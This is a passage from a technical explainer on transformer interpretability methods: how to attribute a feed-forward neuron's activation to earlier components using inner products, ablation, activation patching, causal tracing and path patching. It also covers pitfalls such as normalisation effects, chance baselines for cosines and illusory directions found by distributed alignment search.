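The neuron cancels part of the stream in the original coordinates but strengthens that part in the stretched ones. Two output directions that were perpendicular have a large inner product after the stretching. Both versions of the model compute the same function, so these inner products cannot be facts about what the model computes.

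*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes this argument for interpretability research in general. A vector added to the stream and a vector used to read from it have the same number of entries, so researchers often compare them by cosine or substitute one for the other. But the two transform differently, and Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can convert one into the other consistently under every invertible change of coordinates. The conversion requires a choice of inner product, which researchers seldom state.

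In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022), Dar, Geva and colleagues rewrote a model's inner products in terms of vocabulary items, leaving out LayerNorm. To keep an inner product unchanged, they had to multiply the written vector by the embedding matrix and the input direction by an inverse of that matrix. But with the exact inverse, the highest-scoring words represented a vector poorly. Dar and colleagues therefore used the embedding matrix for both, which gave readable word lists for input directions but no longer preserved the inner products exactly.

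### What normalisation changes

Real transformers have normalisation, which rules out most of these changes of coordinates. RMSNorm divides by a scale proportional to the stream's length. Stretching the second dimension threefold lengthens the stream $(3, 1)$ by a factor of 1.34 and the stream $(1, 2)$ by a factor of 2.72. Because this factor differs from text to text, no fixed adjustment of the weights can make up for it, so the stretched model would behave differently.

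A rotation preserves every length and therefore every scale. The only other linear changes that treat all lengths alike are reflections and a uniform rescaling of the whole stream, and neither alters any cosine. (With LayerNorm, the rotation must also leave the direction $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$ in place, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean.) Rotations also preserve all four inner products, so in a normalised model it is meaningful to ask whether a neuron cancels part of the stream or whether two neurons write similar vectors.

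The overlaps even enter the computation, though only through the scale. When a neuron adds $a$ times $v$ to the stream, the squared length becomes

$$\lVert x + av \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 + 2a\,(v \cdot x) + a^2 \lVert v \rVert^2$$

In the example, the squared length falls from 10 to 5.2 and the scale from 2.24 to 1.61. A later neuron with an input direction perpendicular to $v$ receives nothing from this write, but its normalised reading grows by 39% because the divisor has shrunk. All neurons in that later layer share the same divisor, so the overlap can scale their readings up or down together, while the virtual weights determine which readings the write raises relative to the others.

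Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a different answer to the question of which inner product is meaningful. Their "causal inner product" concerns the last step of the model, where the final stream meets one vector for each token in the vocabulary. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes it as a compensated change of coordinates like the one above:

$$g(y) = A\,(\gamma(y) - \bar\gamma_0), \qquad \ell(x) = A^{-\top} \lambda(x)$$

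Here $\gamma(y)$ is the vector for token $y$, $\lambda(x)$ is the model's final vector for the text $x$, and $\bar\gamma_0$ is a constant. Subtracting the constant shifts all token scores by the same amount, so the output probabilities stay the same for any invertible $A$. Park and colleagues use this freedom to choose coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. According to Yao and colleagues, critics reply that near-perpendicular directions arise easily in high dimensions, so finding them is weak evidence of what the model has learned. This dispute doesn't affect the attribution of a neuron's pre-activation, because the reading and the virtual weight are the same whichever inner product is used to compare concepts.

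### How large is a large cosine?

Even when an inner product measures the right thing, interpreting its size requires a baseline. The cosine between two independent random directions in $d$ dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.036, so 95% of random pairs have a cosine between roughly −0.07 and 0.07.

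The more directions a search covers, the higher the best cosine tends to be by chance. GPT-2 small has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, and among that many random directions, the one closest to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.15 with it. A best match of 0.15 between a neuron's input direction and the output directions of the rest of the model is therefore about what random weights would produce. GPT-2 small has about 623 million pairs of neurons in different feed-forward layers, and the highest cosine among that many random pairs would be a little over 0.2.

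These figures are probably too low for trained models, whose vectors don't spread evenly over all dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings in large models concentrate in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions. If the relevant vectors effectively filled only 100 dimensions, the cosines would have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the largest of 36,864 cosines would be about 0.4. It therefore helps to compare a candidate's cosine with the same neuron's cosines to all earlier output directions, as well as with the theoretical figure.

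*Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* reports that most inner products between input directions and earlier output directions are close to zero. Random directions would give the same result, so this alone doesn't show that neurons are selectively connected. Small values can also add up. Suppose 1,000 earlier neurons each add a vector of length 1 in a random direction. Each contributes only about 0.036 to the reading of a neuron with an input direction of length 1, but the typical size of their sum is 1.1, which is more than a single vector of length 1 could contribute even if it pointed exactly along the input direction.

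### Virtual weights that do nothing

A virtual weight can be far above the chance level and still have no effect on any text the model normally encounters. The earlier unit contributes nothing when it is inactive. If it is active only on texts where the later unit is far below its threshold, its contribution is too small to activate the later unit.

Researchers at Anthropic call such connections interference weights and attribute them to the limited width of the stream. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained small networks to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and recover them. A feature here is a single item of information, such as whether a text is in Hebrew. Ideally, each feature would have a virtual weight of 1 to itself and 0 to all others. That is impossible because the ideal table of weights has 100 independent rows, and a table that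 passes through 20 dimensions can have at most 20. If every feature keeps a weight of 1 to itself, the root mean square of the unwanted weights must be at least 0.2. The same kind of limit applies to GPT-2 small, whose 124 million parameters determine 623 million virtual weights between feed-forward neurons, all passing through 768 dimensions.

When Olah and colleagues trained the network again from a different random start, the intended weights were clearly positive both times, but the unwanted weights were unrelated between the two runs. In a more complicated version with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the intended and unwanted weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights could not separate them. They describe the note as very preliminary, and its networks are far simpler than a language model.

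In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found the same thing in a real but very small transformer with one block, a 256-dimensional residual stream and no normalisation. They computed the virtual weights connecting its input tokens, positions, output tokens and a set of learned features that stand in for the feed-forward layer, and measured how each weight affected the model's predictions.

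Their main example is the token "IN", as in the capitalised word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest virtual weight from "IN" raises the score of the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Any effect this weight has on a prediction makes the prediction worse, but the effect is usually small because other paths through the model reliably outweigh it. Its measured effect was about a thousandth that of the most influential weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effect instead of size moved "E", the correct ending, to second place.

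Some large virtual weights were informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest ones pointed to the Chinese full stop and to pieces of Chinese characters, and they improved the predictions. But overall, a weight's size was a poor guide to its effect. When Turner and colleagues removed the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect, the model's prediction error rose by only about 0.01 nats, compared with the trained model's error of about 3.3. Removing the smallest weights instead increased the error much more. They also cite an earlier observation that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a full-sized model, many pairs of features with a virtual weight between them were never active together across millions of tokens.

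Virtual weights can be corrected for activity, for instance by multiplying each one by the earlier unit's average activation on texts where the later unit is active. This rightly discounts positive weights between units that are never active together, but it can also hide inhibition. A strongly negative virtual weight from an earlier neuron to a later one may be the reason the two are never active together, and the correction would give that connection a score of zero.

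Ordinary neurons are less clearly either active or inactive than learned features, which are exactly zero most of the time. GELU neurons and gated neurons are seldom exactly zero. In three of the four GPT-2 sizes that *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* tested, ranking inputs by virtual weights alone worked nearly as well as ranking them by virtual weights and activity together. This was not true in GPT-2 medium or Qwen2.5-0.5B.

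### Strengthening and cancelling across depth

Stream overlap is useful for describing how layers change the stream. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured it for whole layers of Llama 3.1 70B in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They ran the model on ten grade-school math problems, recorded the vector that each attention and feed-forward layer added, and computed the cosine between that vector and the stream it was added to.

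The first layer's output had a cosine near zero with the stream, so it wrote something new. The next few layers had mostly positive cosines. Through the rest of the first half of the model, the cosines were mostly negative, so these layers tended to cancel part of what was already in the stream. Around the middle, the cosines abruptly became positive. At about the same depth, the layers' outputs became much shorter relative to the stream and stayed that way until the last few layers. Csordás and colleagues interpret the change as a shift from erasing information to strengthening existing features.

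The cosine is a coarse measure of whether a layer strengthens or erases what is already in the stream. An output with a cosine of 0.2 to the stream counts as strengthening, yet its perpendicular part is 98% as long as the whole output. Csordás and colleagues note that a layer can strengthen or erase one thing while adding another, and the new part doesn't show up in the cosine. They also caution that the interpretation may fail if the stream holds many features in overlapping directions. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tracked the same cosine in other models but relied mainly on decoding intermediate predictions and on activation patching, which they consider easier to interpret. They found some signs that models use more of their depth for harder problems, so they disagree in part with the broader conclusion that models don't.

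The result for Llama 3.1 70B does little to show what drives a neuron. A layer that cancels part of the stream may make a large positive contribution to one later neuron and a large negative one to another, but its cosine with the stream is the same in both cases.

### A neuron's own two directions

The inner product of a neuron's output direction with its own input direction shows whether the neuron adds to the direction it reads or subtracts from it, and so how it affects the input to later neurons with a similar input direction. This inner product is like a virtual weight from the neuron to itself, although the neuron never receives its own output. Elhage and colleagues noticed that some neurons have very negative cosines between their input and output directions, and suggested that these neurons clear information out of the stream to make room.

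Gerstner and Schütze computed these cosines for every gated neuron in 12 models, including members of the Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen families. They call a neuron an enrichment neuron if it writes roughly what it reads, and a depletion neuron if it writes roughly the opposite. In all 12 models, the median cosine between the up direction and the output direction was positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, the output direction of a quarter of all neurons had a cosine beyond ±0.5 with at least one of the neuron's two input directions. In layers 7 to 11, the share rose to as much as half. These cosines are far outside the range of chance, since even in the narrowest of the 12 models, whose stream has 896 dimensions, 0.5 is 15 standard deviations from zero.

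More than 80% of these neurons in Llama-3.2-3B were what Gerstner and Schütze call conditional enrichment neurons. Their output direction resembles their up direction, and their gate direction is roughly perpendicular to both. When the gate is open, such a neuron amplifies the residual stream's component along the up direction, whether positive or negative. Cosines very close to 1 were rare, so most of these neurons write a direction related to the one they read, rather than an exact copy. The pattern may be specific to gated neurons, since an earlier study of GPT-2 found depletion neurons mostly in the earlier layers.

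The weights don't fully determine what a neuron does on a given text. One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B looks like a depletion neuron for the word "again". But on texts where "again" was already a weak candidate for the next word, the neuron's gate reading was slightly negative. Swish turns such a reading into a small negative number, which reversed the sign of the activation, so the neuron made "again" more likely.

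Gerstner and Schütze found that neurons enrich the stream in the early-middle layers and deplete it at the end, whereas Csordás and colleagues found that layers erase in most of the first half and strengthen in the second. These findings seem to conflict, but both can be true, because a neuron can strengthen the direction it reads and still cancel part of the stream as a whole. Suppose an ordinary neuron has input direction $(1, 0)$ and output direction $(1, 1)$, and the stream is $(1, -3)$. The cosine between the neuron's two directions is 0.71, its reading is 1, and its output raises that reading. The output's inner product with the stream is still negative, because the stream's second component is larger than its first and has the opposite sign to the output's. Attention layers, which only Csordás and colleagues included, could also account for some of the difference. Neither study computed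 both measures, so how much each explanation matters is unknown.

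## How do ablation, patching and causal tracing test an attribution?

Researchers test whether a neuron depends on an earlier component by changing the component's output, rerunning the rest of the model and measuring the neuron's activation. In ablation, they replace the output with zero, its average or its value from another text. In activation patching, they replace it with the value from a second run. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching in which they first corrupt the input.

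### The procedure for one neuron

Most published experiments measure the model's output, such as the probability of the correct next word. The same steps work with a neuron's activation as the outcome, and the altered run can stop as soon as it reaches the neuron:

1. Choose a clean text on which the neuron is active, and a contrasting text with the same number of tokens on which it is much less active.
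2. Run the model on both texts. Record every component's output at every position, and the neuron's pre-activation and activation.
3. Run the clean text again, but replace one component's output at one position with its output from the contrasting text.
4. Let the layers after that component compute as usual, and record the neuron again.
5. Repeat this for other components and for many pairs of texts.

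*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the pair "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A neuron that makes "Paris" more likely might be active only on the first. Suppose an earlier component writes a vector that means "a place name comes next". The vector is much the same on both texts, so replacing one text's vector with the other's hardly changes the neuron's activation, even if the component's direct contribution is large. A different contrasting text, such as a sentence that doesn't ask for a place, would reveal the component's effect. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) therefore describes the contrasting text as essentially defining the task. Its experiments on multiple-choice questions used one contrast that changed the symbol of the correct answer and another that changed its content.

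Testing each component requires a separate run of the model with that component altered. This is practical for a few dozen layers but takes a lot of compute for tens of thousands of neurons, so researchers often screen neurons with a gradient approximation and test only the highest-scoring ones.

### Direct and total effects

Let $c_i$ be the vector that component $i$ writes at the neuron's position in the clean run, and $c_i'$ the vector that replaces it. As before, $x$ is the stream the neuron reads and $z(x)$ its pre-activation. The direct effect is the change in the neuron when everything else in the stream stays the same:

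$$\mathrm{DE}_i = z(x - c_i + c_i') - z(x)$$

If we also keep the normalisation scale at its value from the clean run, this becomes

$$\mathrm{DE}_i = \frac{w \cdot (\bar{c}_i' - \bar{c}_i)}{s}$$

For the total effect, the components between $i$ and the neuron compute their outputs again after the replacement. If component $j$ now writes $c_j'$ instead of $c_j$, then

$$\mathrm{TE}_i = z(x') - z(x), \qquad x' = x + (c_i' - c_i) + \sum_{j \text{ after } i} (c_j' - c_j)$$

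Using the activation $a$ instead of $z$ gives the corresponding effects on $a$. A negative effect means that the component's original output raised the neuron's value compared with the replacement. If the altered output is at a different token position from the neuron, its direct effect is zero, because the change can only reach the neuron through an attention head.

When the replacement is zero and the scale stays fixed, the direct effect equals the direct contribution with its sign reversed. This experiment can expose a mistake in the code, but it cannot show that the attribution is wrong, because it repeats the same arithmetic. The total effect provides new information because it includes the other layers' responses.

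### Removing components from the example

The four-component example from the second section had a pre-activation of 3.79, to which A and B each contributed 2.53, C contributed −2.53 and D contributed 1.26. The table shows what happens when we replace A or C with zero:

| Change | Stream | Pre-activation, scale fixed | Pre-activation, scale recomputed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | $(1, 2, -1, -2)$ | 3.79 | 3.79 |
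| Remove A only | $(-1, 2, 0, -1)$ | 1.26 | 1.63 |
| Remove C only | $(3, 2, -2, -3)$ | 6.32 | 3.92 |
| Remove A, and C disappears too | $(1, 2, -1, -2)$ | 3.79 | 3.79 |

With the scale fixed, removing A lowers the pre-activation by A's full contribution of 2.53, to 1.26. But removing A also shortens the stream, so the scale falls from 1.58 to 1.22. Dividing by the new scale gives a pre-activation of 1.63.

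Now suppose that C reads what A wrote and writes only the exact opposite. When A writes nothing, C also writes nothing, so the pre-activation stays at 3.79. A's total effect is therefore zero, even though its direct contribution is 2.53.

Removing C also has a surprisingly small effect. Its direct contribution is −2.53, so removing it at a fixed scale would raise the pre-activation to 6.32. However, removing C lengthens the residual-stream vector, which raises the scale to 2.55, so the pre-activation rises only to 3.92. In this example, normalisation cancels about 95% of the predicted change.

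### Zero, average or another text

The size of an effect depends on what replaces the component's output. Suppose that A writes $(1, 0, -0.5, -0.5)$ on average and $(-1, 0, 0.5, 0.5)$ on the contrasting text. If the other components don't respond, the three replacements give these results:

| Replacement for A | Pre-activation, scale fixed | Pre-activation, scale recomputed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Zero | 1.26 | 1.63 |
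| Average | 2.53 | 3.14 |
| Output on the contrasting text | 0 | 0 |

Setting a component's output to zero removes it, but leaves a stream that the trained model may never have encountered. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that replacing the output of attention heads with zero gave noisy results in GPT-2 small. They suggested that later layers may rely on a head's average output as if it were a bias. Arora and colleagues also warn that zeroing may produce activations outside the model's normal range.

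Replacing a component's output with its average keeps whatever the component writes on every text and removes only what varies. If A always wrote the same vector, this replacement would have no effect, although A's direct contribution would still be 2.53. The average also depends on which texts are used. Wang and colleagues studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". An average over such sentences would still contain the information that one name appears twice, which the model needs for the task. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, using only sentences built from the same template so that the grammar at each position stayed the same.

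An average may also be a vector that the component never writes. If a component writes $v$ on half of all texts and $-v$ on the other half, its average is zero. Using the component's output from another text avoids this problem, but the result then depends on which text the researcher picked, so the experiment needs many pairs of texts. Even an output that the component does write on another text may be unnatural in combination with what the other components write on the clean text.

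### Removing and restoring

The procedure above puts one component's contrasting output into a clean run to test what happens when its clean output is missing. Researchers also put one component's clean output into the contrasting run to test whether it is enough to restore the neuron's activation, and the two tests can give conflicting results.

Suppose a ReLU neuron with a bias of −3 receives 2 from component P and 2 from component Q on the clean text, and nothing from either on the contrasting text. Its activation on the clean text is 1. Removing either component there lowers the pre-activation to −1 and the activation to zero, so each component appears necessary. Patching either clean contribution into the contrasting run also gives a pre-activation of −1 and an activation of zero, so by this test neither component appears to matter.

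The opposite can happen when one component acts as a backup. If Q writes on the clean text only when P is missing, removing P changes nothing because Q takes over, but restoring P in the contrasting run still raises the pre-activation. A study that reports only one test can therefore miss components that the other would find. Zhang and Nanda tested only restoring and suggested comparing it with removing in future work.

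### Causal tracing

An early and influential restoring experiment came from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They wanted to know which internal states GPT-2 XL uses to complete factual statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is "Seattle". They tested 1,000 statements that the model completed correctly, using three runs for each:

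1. In the clean run, the model processes the statement normally while the researchers record all its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, here "The Space Needle". The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but set one internal state back to its value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

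The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token after a single layer raised the probability most at layer 15 of 48, by an average of 8.7 percentage points. Meng and colleagues had expected strong effects at the end of the statement, just before the model predicts the answer, but this earlier peak was a new finding.

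Restoring only feed-forward outputs at the last subject token raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, while restoring only attention outputs there raised it by 1.6. Each test restored ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single layer's output generally had a negligible effect. The result therefore doesn't identify any one feed-forward layer as the source.

A restored state may already contain the information that later parts of the model use, or it may matter only because later feed-forward layers at the same position turn it into something useful. To tell which, Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment while holding the feed-forward outputs at that position at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not produce this pattern,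 so the early states acted through the feed-forward layers in the middle of the model.

Causal tracing can also test a claim about a single neuron. Researchers restore an early component's clean activation while holding every layer between it and the neuron at its corrupted values. Any change in the neuron's activation is then the component's direct effect. Letting those layers respond one at a time shows which ones carry the indirect effect.

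Terminology varies between papers. Meng and colleagues use "total effect" for the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, and "indirect effect" for the part of that gap that restoring a state recovers. They treat the input as the cause and the restored state as an intermediate step. If one instead treats the restored component as the cause, their "indirect effect" is that component's total effect as defined above.

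### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure how one attention head affects another along chosen routes. They first run the model on an original sentence, then on one with different names. In a third run, they replace the sending head's output with its output from the second sentence, hold all other heads at their original outputs, and record the receiving head's resulting input. In a fourth run, on the original sentence, they replace only the receiving head's input with the recorded one and measure the model's answer.

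Wang and colleagues used this method to work backwards from the answer. They found three heads in GPT-2 small that had a large positive effect on the model's preference for the correct name, and two that had a large negative effect. They then looked for heads that affect what those three attend to, and continued in this way until they had a circuit of 26 heads.

The routes in these experiments are called direct, but the feed-forward layers between the sender and the receiver are recomputed, so the "direct effect" includes how those layers respond to the change. Measuring the direct effect on a feed-forward neuron, as defined above, requires holding those layers fixed as well. The fourth run is unnecessary because the outcome is the neuron's own value.

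In the four-component example, A affects the neuron both directly and through C. With the normalisation scale fixed, removing A only from the direct route changes the pre-activation by −2.53. Removing A only from C's input changes it by +2.53, because C then writes nothing while A's own output stays in the stream. These two changes sum to the total effect, which is zero. If we recompute the scale, the changes are −2.16 and +0.13, which don't sum to zero. Effects measured route by route need not sum to the total effect, because both routes pass through the same normalisation step.

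Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes from input to output. To illustrate how it works, they write a small network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, so that each route has its own copy of the input:

$$y = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

When all four copies hold the same text, the output is that of the ordinary network. Replacing only $x_3$ with another text tests the route through both layers without changing the other three. A researcher can propose which routes matter, feed a different text into all the others, and measure how far the result moves from the original. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues divide this error by the error of a baseline in which no route matters. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the proportion of the behaviour that the chosen routes explain, which is 100%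 for a perfect explanation.

They applied this to induction heads, attention heads that help a model repeat earlier text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", for example, an induction head helps the model predict "athan". The usual explanation requires only a few short routes, which a researcher might find first from the weights. In a model with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, those routes explained only 28.2% of the heads' effect. Adding routes through first-layer heads that read the same token, or in one case the token just before, raised this to 48.6%.

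The proportion explained is an average, so it can be high even when the explanation fails badly on some texts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest examining those texts separately, since the model may use another mechanism on them. They also suggest reporting the largest error when rare failures matter.

### Sensitivity to the corruption and the measure

Zhang and Nanda checked how much the results of activation patching depend on choices that researchers often treat as details. They repeated the causal tracing experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts, either adding noise to the subject or swapping it for another subject. With noise, the effect of restoring feed-forward outputs had a clear peak around layer 16. This peak was two to five times higher than with swapped subjects, depending on how many layers they restored together.

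Noise may disrupt the model in ways that no real text would. On the sentences about Mary and John, the heads that copy the correct name normally give it 58% of their attention. With a swapped name, they attended just as strongly to the newly correct name. With noise, they gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring an earlier group of heads repaired the model's answer completely after a swap but only about halfway after noise.

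Meng and colleagues had tried other kinds of noise and found similar patterns, though with smaller effects. This answers the objection that one particular noise level produced the peak, but every alternative they tried was still noise. Zhang and Nanda don't claim the original result is false, and on some arithmetic tasks swapping tokens gave a sharper peak than adding noise. They recommend swapping tokens where possible, because both texts are then the kind of input the model normally handles.

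The result of a patching test also depends on how the effect is measured. One head in GPT-2 small works against the correct name, but Zhang and Nanda missed it when they measured that name's probability. The probability was already only 3% in the corrupted run, so no component could lower it by more than three percentage points. The head lowered it by 2.2 points, less than the 2.7 needed to count as an effect. They found the head when they measured the difference between the two names' scores (logits), which can keep falling.

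A neuron's activation has the same limitation. If a ReLU neuron is inactive in the contrasting run, restoring a component that inhibits it cannot lower its activation, so the component appears to have no effect. Measuring the pre-activation as well avoids this problem, although a change in the pre-activation affects the rest of the model only if it also changes the activation.

Restoring several neighbouring layers at once can exaggerate a peak in the measured effect. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. With groups of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect at the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum. The layers may work together, or restoring them all may keep corrupted information from entering between them. In either case, the joint effect cannot be assigned to any single layer, so Zhang and Nanda advise testing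 single layers first.

### Interventions that create unnatural states

Combining parts of two runs can create a state that neither text would produce, even if both texts are natural. Suppose a component's natural outputs all lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first entry from the output $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that replacing single entries eventually causes this problem for almost any shape of the natural outputs. They also found that three common intervention methods produce unnatural states in real models.

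Such states are often harmless. If an altered vector differs from a natural one only in directions perpendicular to a neuron's input direction, the neuron's pre-activation differs only through the normalisation scale. But the altered vector also feeds into other neurons between the alteration and that neuron, and some of these may become active when they normally would not.

Grant and colleagues give a small example with ReLU neurons and no normalisation. One neuron has the input direction $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, as in the four-component example, and a bias of 0. The network's natural inputs are $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$ in class A, and $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ in class B. The neuron's pre-activation is 0 for both A inputs and −1 and −2 for the B inputs, so the neuron is inactive for all four.

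A researcher might try to turn a B input into an A input by adding the average difference between the classes, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. The first B input becomes $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, and the network changes its answer to A, but only because the neuron that is inactive on natural inputs now has an activation of 0.5. In a study of this neuron, the experiment would appear to identify what activates it, although no natural input does.

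### The dispute over patching along one direction

The risk is greater when researchers search for an intervention that works. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find a direction in a model's internal states so that patching along it alone changes the answer as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along such a direction can work even if it is not the direction the model uses.

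Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units, whose output equals its input:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The unit $h_2$ would affect the output, but it is zero for every input. For an input of 1, $h = (1, 0, 1)$. Patching from an input of 3 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden units to $(2, 1, 1)$ and the output to 3, the same output that an input of 3 gives. The patch doesn't change $h_3$; it changes the output because the difference in $h_1$ between the two inputs makes $h_2$ nonzero.

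Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. Patching all the neuron activations in one feed-forward layer slightly increased the model's preference for the correct name, but patching them along a single direction, found with DAS, reduced that preference by 46.7%. The layer's output weights ignore part of this direction, so that part cannot affect the rest of the model. Removing it should have made little difference if the direction were genuine, but the reduction shrank from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream lost little of its effect in the equivalent test, and Makelov and colleagues argue that patching there is less prone to this illusion.

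Liu and Chen (2026) report in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* that Wu and colleagues published a reply disputing how common such cases are in practice. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their three-unit example, because rotating the hidden units gives an equivalent network in which the supposedly illusory direction is the one that carries the input. They argue that this reasoning doesn't apply to the direction in GPT-2, because the rotation would have to mix a feed-forward layer's activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

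Liu and Chen added hidden routes to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The routes had no effect on any of the test prompts, but unusual internal states could activate them. Liu and Chen then switched the routes off to see which successful interventions depended on them. On a task about the pronouns "he" and "she", DAS readily found the hidden routes. For the three kinds of route that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successful interventions depended mainly on the hidden routes.

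An altered state's distance from natural states did not identify these false successes. On the pronoun task, they were on average closer to natural states than the genuine successes were, by two common distance measures. A better test limited every later neuron to its range on natural texts with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's decision disappeared. This worked well when the hidden route pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

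In unmodified models, the same test flagged at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions, and none of the successes from patching the whole residual stream at one position. This suggests that hidden routes are uncommon in ordinary patching. But the test caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination was unusual, so it cannot rule out such routes. In one exception, Liu and Chen barred DAS in Qwen2.5-7B from the main direction it would normally use, and about 30% of its successes on a grammar task then appeared to depend on neurons outside their normal range.

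When studying one neuron, replacing a component's whole output is safer than searching for a direction that changes the neuron. Checking whether the neurons in between stay within their natural ranges also helps, but it is not a complete safeguard. Researchers can also train the search to avoid unnatural states. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a penalty for unusual activity in later layers. On the pronoun task, this reduced the share of DAS successes that depended on hidden routes from nearly all to under 5%. The penalty did not solve the problem when they prevented DAS from using the genuine direction.

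### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues then tested whether they could change a fact by editing the feed-forward layers that causal tracing had identified. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the output weights of one feed-forward layer. It records the layer's pattern of activations at the last token of a subject, such as "Space Needle". It then finds an output vector that would make the model give a new answer, such as "Paris", and adjusts the weights so that this pattern produces that vector. On a standard test with GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Meng and colleagues took this success as support for their claim that these layers store facts.

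According to Makelov and colleagues, Hase and colleagues found that ROME-style edits also work in layers where causal tracing does not locate the fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the original fact was in that layer. To explain this, Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a ROME-style edit, so an edit can also work by activating a route that the model did not previously use.

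Despite this finding, causal tracing may still correctly identify where information passes during a run. Tracing tests whether restoring an existing state brings back the original answer, whereas editing tests whether a new vector can produce a different one. Many layers can write such a vector, because they all add to the same residual stream. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, a successful edit in one of these layers cannot show which of them stored the original fact.

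Activation patching has a related limitation, because a component with a large effect may only pass on or amplify what an earlier one wrote. In *Weight Patching* (2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues address this by replacing weights instead of activations. They take two models with the same architecture, one of which has had extra training in following instructions. They copy the weights of one attention head or neuron from the instruction-trained model into the other, keep the input the same, and measure how much of the instruction-trained model's internal response to instructions appears in the other. For a gated neuron, they copy both input directions and the output direction together.

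Their results suggest that components in early layers provide the signal, attention heads in the middle layers gather and route it, and later components turn it into a response. This method requires a suitable pair of models and can only locate abilities that differ between them. But it shows why a component's large total effect on a neuron doesn't establish that the component is the original source of the signal. A middle-layer head could have this effect mainly by relaying what earlier layers wrote.

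## Which earlier layers drive the neurons behind factual answers?

When a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", feed-forward neurons in its later layers help raise the probability of "Paris". Yu and Ananiadou used inner products to rank the earlier layers that activate such neurons in GPT2-large and Llama-7B. Attention layers took most of the top five places when the answers were languages, capitals, countries or months, while feed-forward layers took the top two for colours and numbers. The study did not test this ranking by altering the layers and measuring the effect on the neurons.

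### The first ranking

Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Residual Stream of Transformers*, used this kind of ranking on a smaller model with 16 layers and 4,096 ReLU neurons in each feed-forward layer. The experiments used 1,000 randomly chosen sentences, and one experiment examined the inputs to feed-forward layer 13 (layer numbers in these studies start at 0). Yu calls neurons in that layer helpful if they raise the probability of the word the model predicts, and unhelpful if they lower it. For each earlier layer, Yu summed the inner products of that layer's output with these neurons' input directions. Yu left out normalisation because the readings with and without it were roughly linearly related.

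Every earlier layer played some part. The sums for attention layers were usually positive and those for feed-forward layers were lower, so the plot zigzags from layer to layer. Yu concluded that attention layers contribute mainly by raising helpful neurons and feed-forward layers mainly by lowering unhelpful ones.

The first half of that conclusion depends on summing over helpful and unhelpful neurons separately, because a combined sum can't distinguish raising one group from raising the other. The second half probably understates how much earlier layers inhibit neurons. An inactive ReLU neuron is neither helpful nor unhelpful, so if an earlier layer pushed a neuron below its threshold, the sums leave out that effect.

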